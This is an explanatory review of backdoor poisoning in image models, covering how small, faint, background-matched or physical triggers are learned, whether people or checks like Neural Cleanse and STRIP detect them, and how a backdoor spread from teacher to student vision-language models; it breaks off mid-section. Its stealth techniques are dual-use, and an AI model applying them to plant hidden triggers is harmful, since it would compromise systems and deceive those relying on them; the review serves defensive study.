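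None of these experiments gives a success rate for a 4 by 4 patch in an ordinary classifier trained on full-size ImageNet photographs. The CLIP result suggests the patch would probably work if the attacker could poison enough pictures, because it already had some effect with 75 examples among 3 million, and extra examples have helped small patches in other experiments. However, the patch would have to survive the developer's resizing and cropping. CLIP learned a 16 by 16 patch better, but that patch has 16 times the area of the square that students tended to miss.

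## Can a patch be faint as well as small?

Liu and colleagues doubted in 2022 that anyone could make a working trigger that was both very faint and very small. Several teams have since tried, and their attacks succeed much more often than Liu and colleagues expected. But most of these attackers calculate the trigger using a trained network or control the victim's training, advantages that someone stamping a simple patch does not have.

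### Faint changes to a hundred pixels

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, limited both the area and the strength of a trigger. Their attack, SIBA, could change at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, and no value by more than 8 levels out of 255. On 128 by 128 face photographs from the VGGFace2 dataset, it could change 1,600 pixels, also about 10% of the picture. They poisoned 1% of the training pictures and gave them the target label.

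The table compares SIBA with two weaker versions under the same limits and with an ordinary visible patch.

| Attack success rate | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, random changes | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Random pixels, calculated changes | 88.5% | 66.4% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| SIBA (calculated pixels and changes) | 97.6% | 91.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
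| Visible BadNets patch | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 98.4% |

To calculate the trigger, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier on similar pictures and looks for the small changes that most raise its score for the target class. When the target was "airplane", the changed pixels lay where an airplane's fuselage and wings usually appear. The victim's network can therefore probably build on features it is already learning from real airplanes, which makes the trigger much easier to learn than a meaningless square.

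The attacker needs some data for this but no access to the victim's training. A stand-in classifier trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 was only 71% accurate, but its trigger succeeded 97.1% of the time. With a twentieth of the data, the success rate fell to 65.4%. The trigger also worked when the stand-in and the victim were different kinds of network.

Smaller triggers still had to be stronger. At 8 levels, SIBA succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 50 pixels, while the random trigger needed about 200 pixels to do as well. With 100 pixels, SIBA needed 4 levels, and the weaker versions needed three or four times as many.

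The matched filter model does not explain the results on faces. It gives the random trigger a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on the larger face pictures, so the trigger should have been much easier to learn on the faces, but it failed on both datasets. Perhaps there were too few examples, since 1% of this face dataset is only 80 pictures.

SIBA shows that a trigger can be both sparse and faint, but its trigger isn't a patch because the pixels can lie anywhere in the picture. The trigger also has six times as many pixels as a 4 by 4 square.

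Gao and colleagues also tested whether people could see the trigger. They showed 20 people five sets of pictures, each with four clean pictures and one poisoned one, and asked which picture had most likely been modified. The participants were right 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With about 100 choices, that difference could easily be chance. The test would be more convincing if some sets had contained a visible patch, to check that the participants were looking carefully.

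### Why one square can matter so much to a vision transformer

The next two attacks put a faint change in one compact square, and both target vision transformers. A vision transformer typically cuts a 224 by 224 picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns the 768 colour values in each square into a list of numbers called a token.

The network then compares the tokens with each other in a step called attention. It calculates three lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, which gives each of them a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form, this is:

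softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function converts the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

This lets a single token have a large influence. If all 196 tokens have the same score, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one token's score is 5 higher than the others, its weight rises to 43%, because e⁵ is about 148. A ResNet's final averaging step, by contrast, weights all 49 cells equally.

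The patch's alignment with the grid should also matter. An aligned 16 by 16 patch fills one token. If it moves 8 pixels across and 8 down, it covers a quarter of each of four tokens. In the matched filter model, each of those four tokens has half the signal-to-noise ratio of a filled token.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023) with a plain white square on ImageNet photographs. They trained two pretrained transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, and two ResNets for one more pass through the data, with 10% of the pictures poisoned.

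| Attack success rate | Square fills one token | Square overlaps four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.3% | 91.1% |
| DeiT-S | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Alignment helped the attack on the transformers by only two to five points. Moving the square also took it out of the very corner of the picture, which might have made a difference by itself. The ResNets, which don't divide pictures into tokens, did slightly better with the moved square, so position probably isn't the main explanation.

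The transformers were less sensitive to a global trigger. Yuan and colleagues blended a faint cartoon into the training pictures, then used the same cartoon at 20% strength to trigger the attack. When the training cartoon was at 2% strength, the attack worked about 95% of the time on the ResNets but only about 21% on the transformers. At 4%, it worked more than 90% of the time on all four networks. The evidence supports the idea that transformers favour patches, but it comes from two small transformers and a short training run.

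### BadViT and the faint token

For their main attack, BadViT, Yuan and colleagues replaced the white square with a pattern calculated to draw as much of the transformer's attention as possible. The attacker needs a copy of the pretrained model that the victim will use, but doesn't control how the victim trains it.

BadViT's calculated pattern needed far fewer poisoned pictures than the white square. On DeiT-T, the square worked 94.2% of the time at 2% poisoning but failed completely at 1%. BadViT's pattern worked every time at 1% and 95.3% of the time at 0.2%. This may be because many ordinary photographs have white corners, so a white square there is weak evidence for any label.

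Unlike SIBA's trigger, the BadViT pattern wasn't designed to look like the target class. Before poisoning, models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.02% of the pictures with the pattern. Training therefore has to create the link between the pattern and the label, and the pattern is meant to make that link easy to learn.

BadViT also gives some evidence that a classifier can learn a tiny patch on a full-size photograph. A 4 by 4 version of its pattern worked 99.87% of the time on 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures. However, the pattern was high-contrast and calculated for the model, and the poisoning rate was 10%. That rate would mean about 128,000 poisoned pictures in the whole ImageNet training set, whereas CLIP began to learn a plain checkerboard of the same size from 75 poisoned pictures.

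Yuan and colleagues then made the full 16 by 16 pattern fainter, again with 10% poisoning. When they limited the change to each value to 64, 32 and 4 levels, the attack worked 100%, 99.96% and 98.05% of the time. When they limited the pattern's total strength instead, it worked between 99.06% and 100% of the time.

It is hard to tell how faint these triggers were. The limits apply to normalised pixel values, which are pixel values rescaled for input to a network. With the usual rescaling for ImageNet, a limit of 64 would allow a change of about 14 ordinary pixel levels, and a limit of 4 would allow less than one. The paper's blending formula would then shrink these changes fiftyfold, leaving even the strongest at less than a third of a level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. But the strongest trigger was visible in some of the example pictures, so the real change must have been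 larger.

In those examples, the stronger versions were visible on plain backgrounds and hard to see on busy ones, as one would expect from masking. The faintest versions were almost invisible on both. These are the researchers' own impressions of a few pictures. They gave no similarity scores for the faint triggers and did not test whether other people could see them.

### PASTA, and visible against faint patches

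In April 2026, Liu, Qiao and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *PASTA*, training transformers on the same kind of patch at different strengths. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who made the 2022 prediction.) They added a random pattern to the central token of ImageNet photographs and continued training a pretrained transformer on these images. Then they tested the trigger in each of the 196 token positions and averaged the success rates.

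| Patch | Strength | Average success over all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Faint, added to the picture | 0.5 | 67.0% |
| Faint, added to the picture | 1 | 79.8% |
| Stronger, added to the picture | 4 | 98.9% |
| Visible, replacing the picture | 20 | 99.3% |

Strength here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A strength of 0.5 spread evenly over a token's 768 values changes each value by about 5 levels out of 255, or less if the researchers measured strength on rescaled values.

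This is the clearest evidence that a network can learn a faint patch without a specially calculated pattern. The averages understate how well the network learned the trigger because they include positions where the patch never appeared during training, such as the four corners, where the added patches mostly failed. In a small convolutional network, by contrast, even a visible patch worked only in almost exactly the position used for training, and its average was about 10%.

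In the full PASTA attack, the attacker has much more control, training the model and then publishing it for others to use. During training, the attacker adjusts the trigger and the weights in turn so that each adapts to the other, aiming for a faint patch that works in any position and barely alters the model's attention. With 1% to 2% poisoning, the average success rate over all positions was 97.7% on ImageNet, 98.9% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and almost 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the model's accuracy on clean pictures was 73.4%, compared with 77.3% for a clean model.

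Even this much control did not remove the conflict between learning and stealth. In tests with a smaller transformer, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues put more weight on keeping the changes to the picture and to the model's attention small, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 10.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

The faint patch was also easy to destroy. A slight blur reduced the success rate of a single patch in a fixed position from 100% to 1.2% on the ImageNet subset and to 27.5% on CIFAR-10, but lowered clean accuracy by at most about one point. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so the network must have been relying largely on fine differences between them, as with the faint checkerboards of Yang and colleagues. Ten copies of the patch restored the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 82%, but they cover 5% of the picture.

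The 2022 prediction was therefore too pessimistic about faint patches, at least for transformers. A 16 by 16 token covers only 0.5% of a 224 by 224 picture, a smaller share than a 4 by 4 square covers on CIFAR-10. But it contains 16 times as many pixels as that square, which gives the network more signal. BadViT succeeded with a high-contrast 4 by 4 patch and a faint 16 by 16 patch. None of these experiments tested a faint 4 by 4 patch, so the prediction may still hold for that combination.

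### Are these triggers really invisible?

Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured stealth with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the total strength of the change. They state that their work involved no human subjects, and these scores agree only weakly with people's judgements of patches.

| | Attack success rate | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible BadNets patch | 99.9% | 29.5 dB | 0.991 |
| Visible BadViT patch | 99.9% | 13.8 dB | 0.992 |
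| PASTA | 99.6% | 57.9 dB | 0.999 |

Even the two visible patches get nearly perfect SSIM scores, because 195 of the 196 tokens are unchanged. PSNR separates the attacks much better, but BadViT's score is suspiciously low. If a patch changes only one token and every pixel stays within its normal range, PSNR can't fall below about 23 decibels. Either the trigger contained pixel values outside the normal range or the PSNR calculation used an unusual scale, so the size of PASTA's advantage is uncertain.

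LPIPS has the same weakness on small images. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the SIBA trigger and the black-and-white BadNets checkerboard both scored below 0.001.

PASTA's change is small. On the usual 0–255 scale, its PSNR on ImageNet corresponds to an average change of 4 or 5 levels within the token. Most people would probably miss that in a busy photograph, but they might notice it against a clear sky. On a typical screen, a flat square 5 levels above a mid-grey background is about 9% brighter, which is enough to see under good conditions. Fine texture of the same strength is harder to see, because the lighter and darker pixels blur together at a normal viewing distance.

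A different kind of attack shows why a limit on the change to each pixel can't replace a human test. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) made patches that cause an unmodified classifier to give a chosen wrong answer. They calculated a separate patch for each picture and let it cover 14% of the picture, with no fixed limit on how much a pixel could change. The method puts the patch where the classifier is sensitive and where texture helps to hide it, and changes the red, green and blue values together to avoid shifting the colour. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against each of four classifiers.

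Dutta and Zhang then showed 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds 20 pairs of pictures, each containing a clean picture and its altered version. Participants could choose either picture as the altered one, or say that both were clean or both altered. They correctly identified only 4.2% of the pictures altered by IAP, which had no limit on how much it could change each value. They identified 94.5% of those altered by a comparison attack that could change each value by at most 16 levels.

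The result shows that a small maximum change doesn't guarantee invisibility. It doesn't show that people would see PASTA, because that comparison patch was 84 pixels wide, about 27 times the area of a PASTA token. Of the faint backdoor triggers discussed so far, only SIBA has been tested with human viewers. BadViT and PASTA may plausibly be invisible, but nobody has tested this properly.

IAP also does not show that poisoning could teach a network to respond to such an inconspicuous patch. Its patches exploit weaknesses that the classifier already has. Their pattern and position also differ from picture to picture, whereas a backdoor needs something that the poisoned pictures share.

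### Patches that match their background

An attacker can also try to hide a patch by matching it to the picture instead of making it faint. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The patch was 56 pixels wide and sat near the bottom right corner. Its colour mixed a fixed grey with the average colour of the area it covered. It also had a texture that was the same in every picture, but weaker on smooth pictures and stronger on detailed ones. The model was supposed to refuse to answer when the patch was present.

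The attacker first plants the backdoor in a "teacher" model by poisoning 5% of its training pictures. A developer then uses the teacher to train a "student" model through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. The attacker also slips pictures with the patch into the student's training data, but supplies no refusals for the student to copy.

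The backdoor spread to the student in all six pairs of models that Fu and colleagues tested on Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs. The success rate stayed at zero until the share of patched pictures passed a threshold, then rose quickly. In one pair, it was zero when 10% of the pictures were patched and 99.4% when 12.5% were. At the highest share used for each pair in this comparison, which was between 5% and 15%, the success rate ranged from 85.0% to 99.8%. On average, the students refused to answer for at most about 2% of clean pictures.

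The threshold comes from the distillation method. If p is the student's probability of refusing, the push towards refusal at each step is proportional to p(1 − p). When p is 0.1%, the push is about 250 times weaker than when p is 50%, other things being equal. The student therefore barely changes at first, but each increase in p makes the next one larger. The same delay would presumably occur with a more visible patch.

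Both training stages changed only the language part of the models and left the image-processing part frozen. The frozen part must therefore have already responded to the patch distinctly enough for the language part to use that response. Frozen networks in Abad and colleagues' experiments mostly failed to learn corner patches on TinyImageNet, but those patches were plain and at most 18 pixels wide.

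Matching the background did not make this patch faint. On smooth pictures, its texture typically changes pixel values by about 40 levels, five times SIBA's limit, and the shift towards grey adds to that. Fu and colleagues describe the patch as stealthy but report no similarity scores or human tests for it. They also didn't compare it with an unmatched patch, so it isn't clear whether the matching made the backdoor harder to learn.

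When the attacker could alter only the teacher and the student's training data stayed clean, the trigger was instead a faint random texture blended over the whole picture at 5% strength. In one pair of models, this attack had a success rate of 73.0%, but the student also refused to answer for 5.0% of clean pictures.

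## Does a visible patch matter if it looks ordinary or appears only at test time?

A visible patch makes an attack less likely to succeed only if someone looks at the image and becomes suspicious. Participants in the human studies looked at the images because researchers asked them to, but in practice it's possible that no one would check them.

Subramanya and colleagues say that a person who inspects a BadNets dataset can easily find the tampering, because the patches are visible and the labels are wrong. But Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sleeper Agent* that developers increasingly collect data automatically. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' students, checking the 3 million photographs in the CLIP experiment would take about 2,750 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

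Someone who buys or downloads a finished model usually can't check its training data. In the outsourced training that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer sees only the finished network, so the company training it can stamp a conspicuous patch on as many pictures as it likes.

People may also see the pictures that the finished model receives. A website moderator might look at an uploaded photograph. Nobody reviews every frame from a car's camera, but passers-by can see a sticker on the road sign.

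### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues tested backdoors in a system that finds and classifies American traffic signs. They used 8,612 pictures and three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, placed near the bottom of the sign and scaled to match it. They pasted the trigger onto stop signs in the training pictures and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

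| Trigger | Marked stop signs read as speed-limit signs | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. A customer who tested each class separately might have noticed the drop.

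A sticker can also cause errors in a network that has no backdoor, so Gu and colleagues checked for that in a second attack, which aimed to make the network misclassify any marked sign. The yellow square lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy on marked signs was 1.3%.

They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, but it shows that a trigger added digitally during training can later work as a physical object.

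The Post-it note on the stop sign is easy to see, but the attacker is relying on people to take it for litter or a prank. The training pictures are riskier for the attacker because they show stop signs labeled as speed-limit signs, and an auditor could spot the wrong labels without noticing the note.

The attacker can choose almost any pattern for such a sticker, which the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) counts as a strength of backdoor attacks, especially in the physical world. An attacker who wants an invisible trigger gives up much of that freedom. According to the review, invisible triggers resemble added noise, so existing denoising methods may stop them.

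### Sunglasses, bandanas and earrings

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without the objects, indoors and outdoors. For each object, they labelled some of the photographs showing it as the attacker's chosen person, then retrained the last two layers of three existing face-recognition networks. The table gives attack success rates when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned. A network without a backdoor would score about 10%.

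| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers. Wenger and colleagues say the attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Because the dataset was small, this is only about 75 to 145 photographs, not far from the few dozen that suffice for a standard patch on CIFAR-10.

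The earrings worked poorly as triggers and also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean photographs, to 63% for DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues doubt that size was the reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. When they edited the pictures to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving other objects off the face lowered the rate, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

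These networks had learned to recognise people by their faces, and most of their weights stayed fixed. They may therefore have had trouble learning anything beside the face, much as Abad and colleagues' frozen networks had trouble learning corner patches.

Size may still matter under worse conditions. The two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, held up best when Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed or added noise to the test photographs. In another test, where the attacker could supply photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset, the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape but stayed at 97% or more for the other four objects tested. Those four included the tattoos, so size can't be the whole explanation.

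Abbasi and colleagues similarly say in their 2025 survey that physical triggers can be highly effective under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

An ordinary object, unlike an odd-looking square, can trigger the backdoor by accident because innocent people use it too. Suppose a face-recognition gate scans 10,000 people a day and 1% of them wear sunglasses like the attacker's. A backdoor that always worked would identify about 100 people a day as the same person, and somebody would probably investigate. The attacker therefore needs an object that looks normal but is rare. Wenger and colleagues' clean photographs contained none of the trigger objects, so their accuracy figures don't measure this risk.

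### Looking ordinary depends on the setting

Wenger and colleagues did not test whether people found the photographs suspicious. The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, who had students judge both a photo filter and a patch showing an everyday object.

The filter was Instagram's Nashville, which changed the pictures drastically. Its PSNR of 12.6 decibels was the worst of all 23 versions in the study. Students who had the original alongside noticed the change 98.6% of the time. Without the original, students called only 33% to 39% of the filtered pictures suspicious, though this was still more than the 12% to 24% for clean pictures.

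Students flagged the everyday object, a mug, more often than the filter. Without the original, they still detected patches as a group at least 89% of the time. Assuming the five patches count equally, the mug's own rate must have been at least 49%, even if students caught each of the other four as often as the most conspicuous one. It was probably much higher.

A mug is a familiar object, but it looks out of place floating over a traffic sign or a house number. Sunglasses on a face or a sticker on a sign fit their surroundings much better. The mug result therefore shows that using a familiar object isn't enough by itself to make a trigger look ordinary, but it provides little evidence of how people would react to a trigger that somebody wears.

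### Keeping the patch out of the training data

Another approach is to hide the patch during training and show it only when using the backdoor. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a method for doing this with correctly labelled pictures. (Saha also led the 2021 study of self-supervised learning, which used visible patches.)

Suppose the attacker wants the network to mistake a mountain bike with a patch for an iPod. The attacker takes a picture t of an iPod and a picture s̃ of a mountain bike with the patch, then looks for a poisoned picture z that minimises:

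‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖²

Here f is the list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent a picture in one of its later layers. Each pixel value in z must stay within 16 levels, out of 255, of its value in t. To a person, z still looks like an iPod, but the network represents it much as it represents the patched bike.

A simplified example shows why this plants a backdoor. Suppose the network represents each picture by two numbers, and its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The network labels the picture "iPod" if the total is positive and "mountain bike" if it is negative.

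| Picture | Representation | Total with weights 1 and 0 | Total with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iPod | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary bike | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Poisoned iPod | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| Bike with patch | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |

With weights 1 and 0, the network misclassifies the poisoned iPod picture. Training corrects this by raising the second weight, which also makes the network label the patched bike an iPod, although no training picture contained the patch.

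Saha and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, retraining only the last layer of AlexNet. They added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class. A 30 by 30 patch at a random position then caused misclassification 56% of the time. Poisoning with visible patches and wrong labels succeeded 58% of the time, so hiding the patch barely reduced the attack's success rate in this setting.

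They argue that how easily an attacker can trigger a backdoor matters more than how visible the trigger is at that moment. An attacker who uses faint noise has to alter many pixels in every picture, whereas a patch only needs pasting on. This is a good argument when nobody checks the incoming pictures. It is weaker when someone does, especially since larger patches worked better. Patches 15, 30 and 60 pixels wide fooled the network 37%, 56% and 88% of the time, and the largest covers 7% of the picture.

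### Can people see the hidden trigger's noise?

Saha and colleagues call their poisoned pictures almost impossible to detect by manual inspection. Liu and colleagues tested that claim by including the pictures in their human study as one of three noise-based backdoors. Students caught these backdoors 70% to 80% of the time, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people can easily detect clean-label poisoning.

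Hiding the patch therefore lowered the detection rate by only about 10 to 20 points. But a more careful attacker might lower it further. Saha and colleagues' attack worked nearly as well when they halved the noise limit to 8 levels, fooling the network 54% of the time. Students caught 49% to 62% of evasion attacks that used noise of about that strength. Noise is also harder to see on the large, busy photographs in most of Saha and colleagues' tests than on the small pictures that made up most of Liu and colleagues' datasets.

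An auditor who notices the noise can discard the pictures but doesn't learn what the trigger looks like. With an ordinary patch attack, the auditor could warn the model's operator to watch for the patch.

A more basic weakness of the original method is that it depends on the network representing pictures as the attacker expects, and further training changes those representations. When Saha and colleagues built their poison around an earlier layer and retrained three layers instead of one, the share of patched pictures that fooled the network fell from 50% to 35%. Souri and colleagues say the attack does not work on networks trained from scratch.

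The Sleeper Agent attack adjusts the poisoned pictures so that training on them changes the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on patched pictures with the target label would. The attacker also retrains a stand-in network several times while making these adjustments, because poisoned data changes how a network learns. On CIFAR-10, with changes again limited to 16 levels, 500 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 85%. The rate fell to 50% with 100 pictures and 25% with 50.

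Hiding the patch makes the attack harder here. Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 pictures with visible patches and wrong labels for a very successful attack that worked on pictures of any class, while Sleeper Agent aimed to change one chosen class into another. Souri and colleagues say people can hardly tell Sleeper Agent's poisoned pictures from clean ones. But Saha and colleagues made a similar claim about pictures poisoned under the same limit on pixel changes, and the students often noticed those pictures.

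### A weak patch in training, a strong one in use

An attacker can also keep the patch in the training data but make it fainter there. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks with triggers of one strength and tested them with another. The table shows their results for a square patch on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Opacity is the patch's share when it is blended with the picture, so at 100% the patch hides the part of the picture beneath it.

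| Opacity in training | 30% in use | 50% in use | 100% in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.9% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| 30% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 100% | 10.3% | 46.5% | 100% |

A network that learned a faint patch also responded to a strong one, but a network that learned a strong patch often didn't respond to a faint one. This matches Flynn and colleagues' finding that a very strong training trigger can backfire if the attacker must use a weaker one later.

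A patch can still be too faint for the network to learn. At 20% opacity, the network hardly learned the patch on CIFAR-10, although it did on handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. Even at 30%, a white patch is far from invisible, since it brightens grey pixels with a value of 100 by about 46 levels, compared with 155 at full opacity. Souri and colleagues likewise note that Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack fails once its patches are too transparent to notice.

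Changing the patch's size is less reliable than changing its opacity. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with a flower 4 pixels wide responded to one 10 pixels wide 84% of the time. But on photographs of faces, enlarging a picture of a bomb from 8 to 24 pixels wide reduced the success rate from 99.8% to 34%, little better than chance. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because the enlarged patch overlaps too little with the original.

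They also tested networks trained on digital patches with real stickers of different sizes at different distances. Success rates were generally lower than with digital patches, but the attack worked when the sticker looked larger than the training patch and failed when it looked smaller. Training with a small patch therefore also helps the attacker by letting the sticker work from farther away.

An attacker who cares more about hiding the patch at test time can instead put some high-opacity patches in the training data. In one test, Lin and colleagues gave half of the poisoned pictures a patch at 70% opacity and the other half one at 10%. Across all the opacities they tried at test time, the attack's lowest success rate was 92.8%, compared with 10.6% for the best attack that used a single opacity in training.

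### What the attacker still has to show

These methods mostly move the risk of discovery to an occasion when the attacker expects less scrutiny.

| Method | What an auditor can see in the training data | What people can see in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking object | a natural picture with a wrong label | an object they may not suspect |
| Hidden trigger | noise, with a correct label | a visible patch |
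| Fainter patch in training | a weaker patch with a wrong label | a full-strength patch |
| Mixed strengths in training | some strong patches, with wrong labels | a fainter patch |

Ordinary-looking objects come closest to avoiding the conflict, because they can be large and high in contrast without arousing suspicion. But they have to suit the scene and be rare enough not to trigger the backdoor by accident. The other methods don't avoid the conflict, because the network still needs a strong enough signal during training, and a larger or more opaque patch usually works better at test time.

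Even when no person is watching, a program may find and cover a patch at test time. Subramanya and colleagues planted hidden-trigger backdoors in several networks, then mapped which parts of an image most influenced the output and covered the most influential spot with a black square. On the transformer ViT-Base, this reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 16.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. It did not help on ResNet-50, because the map failed to locate the patch.

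## Is a patch that people miss also hidden from automated checks?

A patch can be too small for people to notice and still be easy for software to find. A fixed patch looks the same in every picture and affects the model's prediction more than almost anything else in the picture. Three common checks test for these properties in different ways.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced a check that tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label in turn, a program looks for a mask m and a pattern p that make the network give that label to a whole set of clean pictures. It minimises:

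average loss + λ × (sum of the values in m)

The loss is low when the network assigns the tested label to the stamped pictures. The setting λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks. Mask values can be anything from 0 to 1, so a pattern can be partly transparent.

One automated check finds the smallest pattern that makes a network give every picture a particular label. In a network without a backdoor, this pattern is large and about the same size for each label, such as "bird" or "truck". In a backdoored network, a pattern resembling the trigger is enough to force the target label. The check flags any label whose pattern is much smaller than the others.

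A tiny patch should therefore be easier to find than a large one. If forcing an ordinary label on CIFAR-10 takes a mask whose values add up to 100, the label targeted by a 3 by 3 patch would stand out because its mask adds up to only 9. A picture blended over the whole image at 20% strength has a mask total of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, so the search might miss it. On a larger photograph, a 4 by 4 patch should stand out even more, because the masks that force ordinary labels probably grow with the image.

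Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, tested Neural Cleanse on three patches. After reconstructing each trigger, they retrained the network to correctly label pictures that contain it. The table also shows their results for STRIP, a check that blends pictures.

| Patch | Attack success, no defence | After Neural Cleanse | After STRIP |
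|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 yellow square on 32 × 32 traffic signs | 99.2% | 0% | 55.0% |
| Round flag, 40 pixels across, on 160 × 160 faces | 99.4% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| TrojanNN square on 224 × 224 faces | 100% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

Neural Cleanse did best on the smallest patch, as expected, but each test used a different network, so size may not be the only reason. The flag patch also appeared at random positions, which makes it harder to reconstruct.

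Neural Cleanse did worse when the trigger varied. When Zhou and colleagues tested the attack after Neural Cleanse's repair, it still succeeded 21.0% of the time with two flags on each face, 41.2% with three flags, and 12.8% with a single flag of random size.

### Blending pictures together

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests each picture as it reaches the finished model. It blends the picture with many clean ones and runs every blend through the network. Blending a clean picture of a bird with one of a truck or a ship should produce uncertain predictions. If the bird picture carries a trigger, the network may confidently give the target label every time.

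They measure the network's uncertainty about each blend by its entropy:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to label i. If the network splits its prediction evenly between "cat" and "ship", the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "bird" 99.9% and one other label 0.1%, the entropy is about 0.01 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the picture if the average is too low. Entropy measures how unsure the network is about each blend, which is usually related to, but not the same as, whether its answer changes from one blend to the next.

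The defender sets STRIP's entropy threshold using clean pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, their entropy averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 should wrongly flag about 1% of them. Every triggered picture had an entropy below 0.00000001, so STRIP caught them all.

STRIP also detected some triggers that should be hard for Neural Cleanse to detect. It caught a cartoon spread over the whole picture at 30% opacity, and Gao, Xu and colleagues note that large triggers reportedly evade Neural Cleanse. It also caught nearly all the triggered pictures when each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels had its own trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for one unusual label, so it has little evidence to use when every label has a trigger.

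The automated check STRIP detected a small trigger even at 10% opacity, where people could barely see it. With its threshold set to flag 0.5% of clean pictures, STRIP missed only 0.1% of triggered ones.

A very small patch can defeat STRIP, though, because blending damages the patch. Blending two pictures with equal weight halves the patch's contrast. In the matched filter model, a detector with its threshold at half the patch's full signal would then miss it about half the time. Zhou and colleagues likewise attribute STRIP's poor result on the 2 by 2 square to blending. In that test, STRIP also lowered accuracy on clean signs from almost 100% to 77.7%.

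But Gao, Xu and colleagues had caught every triggered picture on the same kind of traffic signs, with another small trigger and the same type of network. The result therefore depends on the particular patch and on how the network learned it. In their own tests, STRIP did worst on the smallest trigger whose size they give, a nine-pixel square on handwritten digits, where it missed 1.85% of triggered pictures at a 1% false alarm rate.

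A trigger's position can also affect whether automated checks detect it. *MISA* (2021) describes backdoored traffic-sign classifiers for which clean and triggered pictures had such similar entropies that no threshold could separate them. Pictures with triggers in the main part of the image sometimes had higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on.

### Looking for two groups in one class

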